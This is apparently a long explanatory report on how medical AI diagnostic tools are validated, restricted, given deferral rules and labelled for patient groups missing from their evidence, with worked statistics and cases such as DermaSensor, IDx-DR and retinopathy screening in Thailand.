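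They would allow thresholds based on race where these correct for poor care, but expect them to be more controversial than thresholds based on sex. Thresholds also need regular review, because a fair threshold may become unfair as disease rates change. Bowel cancer, for example, is becoming more common in younger people and less common in men.

### Why thresholds don't solve the problem for unmeasured groups

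Lowering a threshold makes sense only if someone knows which way the system errs. Suppose a program's scores follow one bell curve in healthy people and another in patients with the disease. The curves have the same spread, and their averages are two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. The table shows what happens in four possible groups if the clinic lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation.

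| The group's scores | Sensitivity and specificity before | Sensitivity and specificity after |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation too low | 69% and 93% | 84% and 84% |
| The same as everyone else's | 84% and 84% | 93% and 69% |
| Half a standard deviation too high | 93% and 69% | 98% and 50% |
| Normal in healthy people, but one standard deviation too low in patients | 50% and 84% | 69% and 69% |

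The change works perfectly in the top row. In the third row, it falsely flags half of the healthy people and finds only a few more cases. In the bottom row, the program is poor at telling sick people from healthy ones, so no threshold will make it work well.

A clinic that has never measured the group can't tell which row applies. It could lower the threshold as a precaution, since that never reduces sensitivity, but it wouldn't know how far to lower it. To be sure of missing nobody, it would have to refer the whole group to a doctor, which would effectively exclude the group.

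### DermaSensor and studies after authorisation

Regulators can also let a product onto the market and require the missing evidence later. In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a suspicious spot on the skin and uses AI to analyse the light that returns. It helps doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over. The device displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and gives lesions in the second group a score from 1 to 10.

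In the main trial, 30 primary-care doctors examined 1,579 lesions on 1,005 patients. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers and other high-risk lesions, compared with 83.0% for the doctors. But it cleared only 20.7% of harmless lesions, compared with 54.2% for the doctors, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* (2024) reproduces.

The trial provided little evidence on dark skin. Dermatologists classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns). Of the trial's 1,005 patients, 276 had skin of types IV to VI, but only 18 had type VI and only seven were Black. Patients with types IV to VI had just 12 melanomas, including some severely abnormal moles that the FDA counted in the same category. The device found ten of the 12 and the doctors found eight.

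The FDA took this as a suggestion that the device was safer than the doctors alone, but the evidence is weak. Finding ten of 12 melanomas is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 52% to 98%. The device also flagged about 74% of the harmless lesions in the same analysis for these skin types. A device that flagged 74% of lesions at random would find at least ten of 12 melanomas about a third of the time.

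DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) describes the device's sensitivity for all skin cancers as consistent across skin types, reporting 96.5% for types I to III and 92.2% for types IV to VI. The confidence interval for the darker types runs from 82.1% to 96.8%, so a substantial gap is still possible. These figures also include more common and less dangerous skin cancers, so they don't show whether sensitivity for melanoma is consistent across skin types.

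The FDA kept all skin types on the label but added a caution that, for a suspicious pigmented lesion on types IV to VI, the decision to refer "should be primarily based on clinical concern." This is a form of mitigated deployment that relies on the doctor to catch the device's errors, but the doctors themselves missed four of the 12 melanomas. In a separate study using images, doctors correctly referred melanomas on type IV skin 72.7% of the time without the device and 57.8% with it. Those figures come from only two lesions, but they show how a false "Monitor" result could lead a doctor to abandon a correct referral.

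The label excludes people under 40, among whom the device found five of seven melanomas, but only cautions about the group where the result was ten out of 12. With so few cases, the two results are too close to distinguish. An age limit is much easier to defend in law and in public than a limit based on skin colour.

According to The Hospitalist, the FDA made DermaSensor's authorisation conditional on further testing in groups representative of the US population, including those with few melanomas in the earlier studies. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, welcome the requirement but would ideally want such evidence before release. They also note that later products can use DermaSensor as a predicate, so competing devices could reach the market before the results of this testing are available.

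The company's follow-up study started in October 2024 and should finish collecting its main data in April 2027, more than three years after authorisation (BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*). The compendium, published 22 months after authorisation, lists no results from the study. The company plans to enrol 396 people aged 40 or over with a lesion that might be melanoma, and to compare doctors' decisions with and without the device (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*). People of any ethnic group can join, but the public entry criteria set no minimum number of participants with darker skin types.

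That is probably too small. At the main trial's rate, 396 patients with a similar mix of skin types would include about five melanomas on types IV to VI. Even if every participant had darker skin, there would be about 17 melanomas, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within 14 percentage points. The actual number may be higher, because this study includes only lesions that look like melanoma. But reaching 139 melanomas at the main trial's rate would take about 3,200 patients with darker skin. A required study protects future patients only if the regulator specifies how many people from the missing group the study must include and what happens if the results are late or poor.

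The FDA has since written a similar approach into its rules for skin devices that dermatologists use. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) requires makers to test across ages, body sites and skin types, and to collect data after release unless the FDA decides they don't need to. Labels have to identify groups for whom the device hasn't been validated or may not work as expected. The same order moved these devices into a lower risk class, although most of the FDA's outside advisers had wanted more information about how the devices perform in real use.

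### Change plans agreed in advance

If the follow-up study found a problem on dark skin, the company might want to retrain the algorithm or move its threshold. A significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can avoid this. In its original submission, the company includes a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

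This fits a group already on the label. DermaSensor's maker could commit to retraining the device once it had data on a set number of melanomas on darker skin, and to releasing the new version only if it passed a predefined test and performed no worse for anyone else. The device would then keep improving, as mitigated deployment requires, in steps the FDA had already examined. For the dermatologists' devices, the agency warned that an algorithm that can change would very likely raise new safety questions.

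It is less clear that a plan could add a new group. The US rule on major changes in intended use exempts changes in a cleared plan, so Digital Diagnostics could propose lowering IDx-DR's minimum age to 8 once a study of young patients had met agreed targets. The FDA might refuse, because a new age group can bring risks that nobody foresaw when writing the plan. If it agreed, the company would avoid a second review but would still have to pay for the study. A plan also permits a change without requiring it, so a company that loses interest in the excluded group can leave the plan unused.

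### Silent trials and local validation

A hospital can run a silent trial without waiting for the maker. It keeps the system's results hidden and later compares them with its own patients' diagnoses. In DermaSensor's main trial, for example, neither doctors nor patients saw the device's output, and every lesion was biopsied.

The length of a silent trial depends on what the hospital wants to know. The table assumes that 5% of patients have the disease, that sensitivity and specificity are both about 90%, and that the hospital wants to measure each to within five percentage points.

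| Patients screened a year | Time to measure specificity | Time to measure sensitivity | Sensitivity in a group making up a tenth of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 months | 14 years | 139 years |
| 2,000 | 4 weeks | 17 months | 14 years |
| 20,000 | 3 days | 7 weeks | 17 months |

A small clinic will never learn on its own how many cases the system misses in a minority group. In *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device*, Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested DermaSensor on 150 patients at three dermatology clinics. The device flagged all 22 cancers, but it flagged 138 of the 150 lesions. The study shows clearly how often the device raises false alarms, but only three of the cancers were melanomas, too few to show much about how well it detects melanoma on any skin type.

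Most of the cost comes from establishing the right answer, particularly for patients the system clears. If a specialist charged $30 to check each photograph, checking 2,780 patients would cost about $83,000. The clinic could save money by checking everyone the system flags and a random sample of the rest, but the estimate would be less precise because each missed case in the sample would represent several others. The clinic would also have to install the software, match records and decide what to do with the results. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* recommends defining the responsibilities of clinical, informatics, procurement, financial and legal staff, as well as the vendor, though in a small clinic one manager may do most of those jobs.

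The hospital also has to repeat the check, because patients, equipment and software change. Tseng and colleagues warn that a method for reducing bias may work on the data its developers used and fail at another hospital, so the group-specific thresholds and retrained models described above need the same repeated checks as the original system.

Counting how many patients the system flags is the easiest regular check. If a clinic screens 170 people a month and the system normally flags 34 of them, the clinic would notice a jump to 51, but not a moderate fall in sensitivity. Small clinics are therefore better off letting a regional network or a large hospital with similar patients and equipment measure sensitivity, and using their own time to confirm that the system behaves the same way at their site.

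## Can a system recognise the patients it should not judge?

An age limit or a caution about skin tone applies to everyone in a group alike. With deferral, a hospital can instead test each case as it arrives and pass it to a person if the system is unlikely to judge it correctly. This could spare the hospital from excluding whole groups, provided the test picks out the right patients.

### Group rules and case-by-case tests

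A rule based on group membership needs little information. A receptionist can apply IDx-DR's age limit from a date of birth, before anyone takes a photograph. But such a rule works only if group membership predicts the system's errors, and only as well as it predicts them. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a retinal pigment score, which measures from a photograph how dark the back of the eye is. The scores correlate with ethnicity but overlap substantially between ethnic groups. If a program did badly on dark retinas, excluding an ethnic group would exclude some patients with lighter retinas and admit patients from other groups with dark ones. A limit based on the score would avoid both mistakes.

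| Rule | What the clinic needs to know | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Date of birth | Teenagers whose eyes look like adults' | Adults with unusual eyes |
| Scanner limit | Make and model | Patients with good images from an unlisted scanner | Patients with poor images from a listed one |
| Test of each image | The image, and how it compares with earlier ones | Patients with odd images that the program would read correctly | Patients with ordinary-looking images that it reads wrongly |

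Testing the image also can't replace a rule that excludes a group of patients when the reason for the rule isn't visible in the image. IDx-DR's label excludes pregnant patients because their retinopathy can worsen quickly after a clear result. Their photographs may look normal, so the clinic has to ask patients whether they are pregnant.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain predictions

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the data a system has learned from. In a typical version, software reduces each training image to a list of numbers, called features, that describe things such as texture and colour. It does the same for a new image and measures how far the new numbers are from the usual ones. A simple measure of distance is

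d = √(Σ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)²)

where xᵢ is the new image's value for feature i, and mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the training images. The developer then picks a cut-off, such as the distance that 95% of familiar images fall within, and the system defers anything beyond it. That cut-off also defers 5% of ordinary patients.

A detector that measures how far a new image is from the training images is easier to build because the developer doesn't need to know any patient's diagnosis. But distance alone doesn't show whether a prediction is wrong. A photograph with a strange colour tint may be far from the training images and still easy to read. The system may also misjudge an early melanoma that resembles a mole, even if it is close to thousands of training images.

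Other methods use the prediction instead of the image. The simplest relies on the probability the program gives to its answer, and defers a case at 55% but not one at 97%. Neural networks often give probabilities that are too high, as Goetz and colleagues point out, so developers may also train several versions of a program and check whether they give the same answer.

Versions of a model can disagree because of gaps in their training data or because of the case itself. If they disagree about a child's chest X-ray because they learned only from adults, more X-rays of children should help. If they disagree because the image is blurred, the patient needs a new image. But versions trained on the same patients can share a gap and agree on a wrong answer.

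### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For example, a hospital might want the set to contain the correct answer for at least 90% of patients.

1. The hospital runs the program on 99 calibration patients, whose diagnoses doctors have already established.
2. For each patient, it subtracts from 1 the probability the program gave to the correct diagnosis. If the program gave it 80%, the score is 0.2, so a high score means a bad prediction.
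3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.6, the hospital keeps any diagnosis with a probability of at least 40%. A patient with a 95% probability of being healthy gets only "healthy". At 55%, the patient gets both "healthy" and "disease", and the hospital defers the case.

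The guarantee holds if the new patient is drawn from the same population as the other 99. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. With n calibration patients and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The 90% is an average over everyone. If the set is right for only 72% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but for 92% of everyone else, the average is still 90%. If 5% of people have a disease, the set could omit the correct diagnosis for all of them and still be right 90% of the time, as long as it was right for 95% of healthy people.

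A hospital can fix this by calibrating separately within each group, and separately for sick and healthy people, but each calculation needs its own patients, at least nine for a 90% guarantee. The IDx-DR trial had about three Asian adults with retinopathy. With three patients, the formula uses the fourth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method would have to keep "disease" as a possibility for every Asian patient and could never clear one.

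Nine patients are enough to use the formula, but a cut-off based on so few varies a lot. There is about a 13% chance that the resulting sets will contain the correct answer for fewer than 80% of later patients in that group.

### A deferral rule with a limit on errors

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule for deciding which predictions a hospital could use without human review. The main program uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will stay longer than 72 hours. It was wrong for 222 of 1,000 test patients. Its confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer, from 50% to 100%.

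The hospital first sets a limit on the error rate among released predictions, such as 20%. It also fixes 26 possible confidence thresholds in advance: 0.50, 0.52 and so on up to 1.00. For each threshold, it finds the calibration patients whose predictions are at least that confident and counts how many of those predictions were wrong. It then calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit:

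P = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here n is the number of predictions above the threshold, k is how many were wrong, α is the limit, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients from n. This is an exact binomial test. A threshold passes if P is no more than 0.05/26, or about 0.0019. The hospital divides by 26 because it tests 26 thresholds, and each test is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck. It uses the lowest threshold that passes, since this releases the most predictions. If none passes, it releases nothing. If later patients resemble the calibration patients, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate is within the limit.

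The test is strict. Even with no errors, a threshold needs 29 released predictions to pass at a 20% error limit, and 60 at a 10% limit. Yu and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that works almost exactly like a fixed confidence cut-off. The simpler rule released 76.5% of predictions, and 18.4% of those were wrong, which is below 20% but not by enough to rule out chance. If 382 of 500 calibration patients were above a threshold, it would pass only if the predictions for about 54 of them (14%) or fewer were wrong.

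Yu and colleagues split the 1,000 patients at random into calibration and evaluation halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Limit on errors | Predictions released, on average | Splits in which the rule released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None (simpler rule) | 76.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 15.0% | 49.9% |
| 15% | 0.7% | 94.6% |
| 10% | Almost none | 99.9% |

The error rate exceeded the limit in fewer than 1% of splits, so the guarantee held, mainly because the rule released so few predictions. More calibration patients would let it release more. The certified rule also rejected a bad model at all three limits. That model's AUC for predicting long stays was only 0.55, close to guessing, but the simpler rule still released 86.5% of its predictions.

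For programs that predict death in hospital, the certified rule released 86% to 97% of predictions with an error limit of 10%. But few of these patients died. In the dataset from about 200 US hospitals, 9.2% did, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would stay within the limit while missing every death. A screening clinic would need to limit the share of sick patients the program misses, and certifying that limit requires calibration patients who have the disease.

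Confidence also doesn't identify most mistakes. Of the main program's 222 errors, 141 were confident enough for the simpler rule to release them. In one, the program gave a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function a 78% probability of a short stay, but the patient stayed more than three days. Deferral still helped somewhat, because 34.5% of the deferred predictions were wrong. If staff corrected 80% of the deferred errors, the total would fall from 222 to 157, compared with 180 if the hospital deferred the same number of cases at random.

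The simpler rule also included a score for how well the program explained each prediction. Yu and colleagues found that the score made almost no difference, since confidence alone gave the same decision for 99.4% of patients.

### Why an unmeasured group breaks the guarantee

The binomial test assumes that the calibration patients are a random sample of future patients. Yu and colleagues met this assumption by splitting a single set of patients at random. A hospital can't do that with patients it hasn't seen yet.

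Suppose 95% of a hospital's calibration patients belong to a group in which 4% of released predictions are wrong, and the other 5% belong to a group in which 40% are wrong. If the hospital releases the same share of predictions in both groups, the overall error rate is 5.8%. With enough calibration patients, the system meets a 10% error limit, and the guarantee holds for the hospital as a whole but not for the smaller group. If the hospital then opens a clinic where half the patients come from the smaller group, the error rate there is 22% and the guarantee no longer holds.

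Such differences arise partly because the same score can indicate different risks in different patients. In the Ugandan tuberculosis study, an older woman's score had to be nearly twice a younger man's to indicate the same risk.

To certify a threshold for the small group alone with a limit of 10%, the hospital would need at least 60 predictions without an error, but its 500 calibration patients would include only 25 members of that group. No threshold would pass, so the rule would release no predictions for them. This would amount to selective deployment, even though no label required the hospital to exclude anyone. Fixing a single threshold in advance would reduce the minimum from 60 predictions to 29, but the hospital would still have to find and diagnose more patients from the group.

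### How deferral can widen the gap between groups

Releasing only confident predictions usually raises average accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that it can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. This tends to happen when a program has learned a misleading shortcut, such as treating a portable X-ray machine as a sign of pneumonia. The program will then confidently diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients X-rayed on portable machines.

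The table gives an invented example with 900 patients for whom the shortcut does no harm and 100 whom it misleads.

| | 900 patients | 100 misled by the shortcut | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Predictions released | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Accuracy of released predictions | 96% | 60% | 94% |

Among the 900, the program assigns low confidence to most of the cases it gets wrong, so deferral reduces the errors from 90 to 27. Among the 100, its confidence is as high when it is wrong as when it is right, so deferral removes half of the correct predictions along with half of the errors. The gap in error rates between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 36, but a manager who sees only the average would think the system had improved for everyone.

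Deferral worked better in the 2020 study when the program was already equally accurate in every group. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, describes accuracy before deferral as a strong indicator of how large the gap between groups will become. It recommends the study's remedy of training the program to do as well as possible in the group where it does worst. The usual version of this training requires developers to know each patient's group and to have enough patients from each, so it offers little to a group missing from the data.

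The 2026 results from intensive care are more encouraging for whole populations. Deferred predictions were wrong more often than released ones in all 18 combinations of program and dataset that Yu and colleagues tried. But the comparisons pool all patients, so they don't show whether any group did worse.

Even when the program's released predictions are equally accurate in every group, it may defer one group far more often. In the example, it gives no answer to half of the 100 patients, compared with a fifth of the others. Goetz and colleagues warn that this could repeatedly turn away people from groups that already get worse care. Deferral does little harm if a good clinician sees the patient promptly, but where there is no clinician, it amounts to exclusion.

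### Checks that fail on unfamiliar images

A check for bad inputs is a program too, usually built from the same kind of data as the system it protects, so Goetz and colleagues expect it to fail on some of the patients who need it most. For medium- and high-risk uses, they advise against relying on such checks alone and want a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient.

*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a program from the Singapore Eye Research Institute in house-to-house screening in India. The institute had developed the program on photographs that experts took with hospital cameras after widening the patients' pupils. In India, field workers with little training photographed 20,489 eyes using a handheld camera, without widening the pupils.

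The program should have rejected images too poor to grade, but it recognised only 65% of them, and 41% of the images it rejected were gradable. Those figures imply that about 3,300 eyes had ungradable images and that the program graded roughly 1,150 of them. It also identified only 63% of the eyes that needed referral.

A system that rejects nothing is no better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared three programs on 500 eyes, 16 of which specialists judged ungradable. Two of the programs graded every eye. One of these reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while the specialists found it in 27%. A clinic would notice that quickly by counting positive results. The other reported a believable 21% but missed almost a third of the cases, which a clinic would not notice by counting.

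### Eye screening in Thailand

The quality check in Google's retinopathy program rejected many images, which caused a different problem in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an eye doctor, who typically replied within one or two weeks, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). The program could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics that were trying it, and observed and interviewed the nurses.

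MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject anything below a set standard. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some of their pictures were blurred or had dark areas.

At first, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. The internet was also slow, so each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

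Following up these patients made medical sense. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites evidence that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, and nearly a third of such patients in the IDx-DR trial had retinopathy. But in the same study, human readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. Some images that fail a program's standard may be readable to a specialist.

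The mistake in Thailand was to give rejected patients less than they had before. Under the old system, a specialist looked at the photograph before anyone asked the patient to travel. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that Google's team restored this step during the study by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patients' records, to check that a referral was necessary. This saved some patients a journey, but it used specialists' time, and the shortage of specialists was the reason for trying AI.

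The program still rejected many images in the larger Thai trial that followed, where it performed about as well as specialists. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% of images rejected. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the paper on that trial, reports that 31.5% of patients needed a referral because of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

Many studies leave these patients out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images when reporting how well AI detected retinopathy. This can hide many missed cases. Suppose a program catches 95% of cases among the patients it accepts, but rejects 20% of patients, and the disease is twice as common among those it rejects. It then catches only 63% of all cases. If 22% of the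 rejected patients reach a specialist, as in the control group of the ACCESS trial, the share of cases caught rises to about 71%.

### Scoring how unusual each patient is

A US think tank has proposed warning doctors about unusual images before they use a program at all. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* calls the idea Digital Similarity Analysis. A hospital would upload the patient's image, and software would compare it with the images the maker used to train and test the program. The combined score would include:

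- the image's similarity to the training images as a whole,
- the share of training images that closely resemble it,
- its similarity to the test images as a whole, and
- its similarity to the single closest test image.

The test images would count for more, because the maker has checked the program's performance on them. If the patient's image were an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the program, have its result checked another way, or trust it less. The scheme would be voluntary, and makers could keep their images private.

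Paragon Health Institute objects to demographic rules because a program may be able to read images from some patients in poorly represented groups but not from some in well-represented ones. The criticism is fair, since the retinopathy program from Singapore did well in Zambia, where a rule based on nationality would have kept it out. A similarity score could also catch differences between scanners, which labels often don't cover.

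But the proposal includes no trial results. Paragon Health Institute accepts that an outlier score doesn't predict an error, and that researchers still don't know how dissimilar an image must be before a doctor should worry. The software would also use general measures such as brightness and contrast, because makers don't want to reveal the features their programs rely on. It could therefore flag a harmless difference in lighting and miss a small detail that causes the program to make an error.

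Similarity to the closest test image is a particularly weak measure. DermAssist's published test set, for example, had only one sample of the darkest skin type. A new patient with the same skin type and a similar lesion might match it closely, but one sample is almost no evidence of the program's accuracy. Telling the doctor how often the program was right for the 200 most similar test patients would be more useful. At 5% prevalence, only about ten of them would have the disease, so the doctor could also see that a sensitivity of 90% had a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

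Researchers could test the idea silently by checking whether the program makes more errors on the images the software flags. Yu and colleagues made the same comparison using confidence and found error rates of 34.5% among deferred predictions and 18.4% among the rest. Paragon Health Institute suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million US veterans. That population is easily large enough to compare error rates, but the pilot couldn't show how well the score works for children.

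If Digital Diagnostics wanted to replace IDx-DR's age limit with a similarity score, it would have to show that the program is accurate on the children's photographs that pass. That would require data from many children with confirmed diagnoses, which the company could instead use to ask the FDA to lower the age limit.

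## How should the limits of a system's validity be communicated?

Knowing that a system may be wrong about a patient helps only if somebody acts on it. The clinician or patient may need to know that the system works less well for people like this patient, that nobody has tested it on such people, or that this particular result is unreliable. Each calls for a different response, but a general warning to "use with caution" leaves the reader to guess which is true.

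### Three messages and the evidence they need

A maker can say that a system works less well for a group only after measuring it in that group and finding a difference too large to attribute to chance. The maker should also say which type of error is more common. If 5% of young patients have the disease, for example, IDx-DR's negative results in that group are right about 99% of the time, but most of its positive results are false alarms. A doctor told only that the program is "less accurate in children" might wrongly distrust the negative results.

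To say that nobody has tested a system on a group, the maker only has to count how many members of the group were in the test data and how many of them had the disease. This is the easiest warning to support, but the maker has little commercial reason to give it. If similar systems have worked well in the group, the maker should say that too.

To say that a particular result is unreliable, the maker needs proof that results with the same warning are wrong more often than others. Yu and colleagues found this for deferred predictions in intensive care. This message usually comes after the test, whereas a clinic can give the other two messages beforehand, when the patient can still choose something else.

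The table gives possible wordings for an eye-screening program, using figures from the studies of IDx-DR.

| Message | For a clinician | For a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Works less well | "The program wrongly flags about 21 in 100 healthy patients aged 8 to 21, compared with 9 in 100 healthy adults. Its detection rate is similar. Confirm any positive result with an eye examination." | "This test gives more false alarms in people your age. If it's positive, your eyes may well be healthy, but an eye doctor needs to check them." |
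| Not tested | "The trial included 12 Asian adults, too few to show how often the program misses disease in this group. Similar programs have worked well in south Asian patients." | "Very few Asian people took part in the trial of this test, so we can't be sure how well it works for you. You can have it today, or we can book you an eye examination instead." |
| Result unreliable | "Image too poor to grade. This is not a negative result. In the trial, 10 of 33 such patients had retinopathy. Retake the image or refer." | "We couldn't get a clear enough picture, so we don't have a result. Some people with unclear pictures do have eye disease, so please don't skip the follow-up." |

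The wordings for patients describe the gap as a fault in the test or its evidence, because "the test doesn't work on people like you" can sound as if the patient were the problem. They also contain fewer numbers, which may be overcautious. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, in which giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly and vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. A clinic could therefore offer the figures to any patient who wants them.

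### Model cards and Model Facts labels

Most current disclosure rules borrow from the model card, a short document that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. In it, a developer states what a model is for, what data it was trained and tested on, where people should not use it, and how well it performs for each relevant group and combination of groups. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other people, a problem that separate figures for age and sex could have hidden.

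Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea for hospitals in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their one-page "Model Facts" label resembles the panel on a packet of medicine. Their example, for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital, has sections on the model's purpose, performance, directions and warnings. Under one warning, staff should not use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because its developers had not trained or tested it on patients there.

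A model card can only report results that somebody has measured. If the developer never checked performance by skin tone and the card has no line for it, a reader may not notice the omission. Requiring an entry for each major group, even if the entry is "not measured", would show readers which groups were not measured.

### What the FDA and the EU would require

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that labelling explain that a device uses AI, what information goes into it, what its output means and how it fits into a clinician's work. The maker should also describe the development and test data and any known limitations, including situations in which the device may not perform as expected. The labelling would also include the subgroup results that the agency recommends. The draft provides an example of a completed model card, but makers can use another format. It also suggests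 including a card in the public summary of the authorisation, which would fill many of the gaps that reviewers have found in those summaries.

The draft recommends checking that users can find and understand the information they need. This check matters as much as the list of what to include, since a doctor may never see a subgroup table on page 40 of a manual.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to supply instructions clear enough for a "deployer", such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for specific groups the maker intends it for. For medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028, the same postponed date as the Act's data requirements.

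The phrase "when appropriate" leaves unclear which groups the maker must report on, and the instructions may omit groups outside the intended purpose. Article 13 is also written for the hospital, so it doesn't ensure that patients are told anything. The hospital would have to turn the maker's instructions into an explanation a nurse could give patients in a screening clinic.

### The US reversal on source attributes

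The United States already has a binding disclosure rule for some medical AI, but it ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. It finalised this rule, known as HTI-1, in December 2023. The rule covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified software, such as sepsis alerts. According to HHS (2023), certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines these tools to include any decision-support technology that learns relationships from data, whatever its level of risk.

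From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included the tool's funders, intended population, known limits, training data, validation and performance. Developers could mark some entries, such as external validation, as unavailable. Even an entry marked unavailable was useful, because a hospital could see what was missing before it switched the tool on.

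In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would scrap these requirements. Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes ONC's argument that there was "no publicly available evidence" of benefits to patient care, such as hospitals removing deficient algorithms or testing them on local data. But the disclosure rule had been in force for less than a year. To produce such evidence in that time, a hospital would have had to read the information, test or reject a tool because of it, and publish what happened.

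ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed, but still removes the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers also no longer have to keep source attributes up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards alone cost.

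According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified its final decision by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms. But a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some replied that the cards' main readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

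That reply is convincing. Most doctors don't read the full evidence on a drug before prescribing it, but they rely on hospital pharmacists and committees who do. Because clinicians rarely use the details at the bedside, it makes sense to simplify what they see, but the people who choose the software should still get the details.

The other safeguards also leave a gap. Many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The nondiscrimination rule still requires hospitals to look for discrimination in a tool, but the certification programme will no longer require developers to supply the information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again after each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

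### Do warnings change what clinicians do?

ONC's doubt about bedside use has some experimental support. Clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

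| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A label instruction to rely on their own judgement helps doctors only if they can still do so after seeing the AI's answer.

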